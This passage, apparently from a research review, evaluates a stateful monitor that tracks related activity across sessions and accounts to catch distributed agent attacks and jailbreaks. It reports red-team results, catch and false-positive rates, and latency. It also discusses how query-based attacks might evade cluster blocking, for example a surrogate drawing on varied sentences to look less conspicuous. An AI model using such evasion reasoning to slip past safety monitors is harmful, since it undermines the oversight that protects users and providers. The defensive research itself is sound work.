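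A block would also make the model inaccurate, because the solver would receive refusals for every point in the region, whatever its true loss, and fit them alongside values from before the block. If the failed steps made the solver reduce its radius, it would keep searching inside the blocked cluster. Direct searches have much the same problem, since both attacks in the table are of that type. A surrogate that chooses from a varied pool of sentences, as Lee and colleagues' did, might be less conspicuous.

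This defence is based on a monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026). They designed it for a different threat, in which an attacker splits a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks and gives them to AI agents through separate accounts. Six people who fully understood how the monitor worked spent two months trying to defeat successive versions. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same jailbreak across sessions and accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions.

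In simulated traffic with 100 honest conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 85% of the attacks while refusing something in 4.3% of honest conversations. A standard monitor had to affect 9.0% of honest conversations to catch as many. The tenfold increase in wrongly blocked queries that Sabolić and colleagues measured came from a different kind of comparison. They added cluster review to an unchanged classifier, so the combination could only block more, whereas Brown and colleagues adjusted the thresholds and compared the monitors at the same catch rate. A provider that adds group review could likewise relax its checks on single queries, though this would let through more of the attacks that need only one query.

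The monitor added negligible delay to about 99% of requests, because it rarely calls the language model that reads across conversations. However, its advantage shrank as honest traffic grew, and a large provider handles far more honest traffic than the simulation included.
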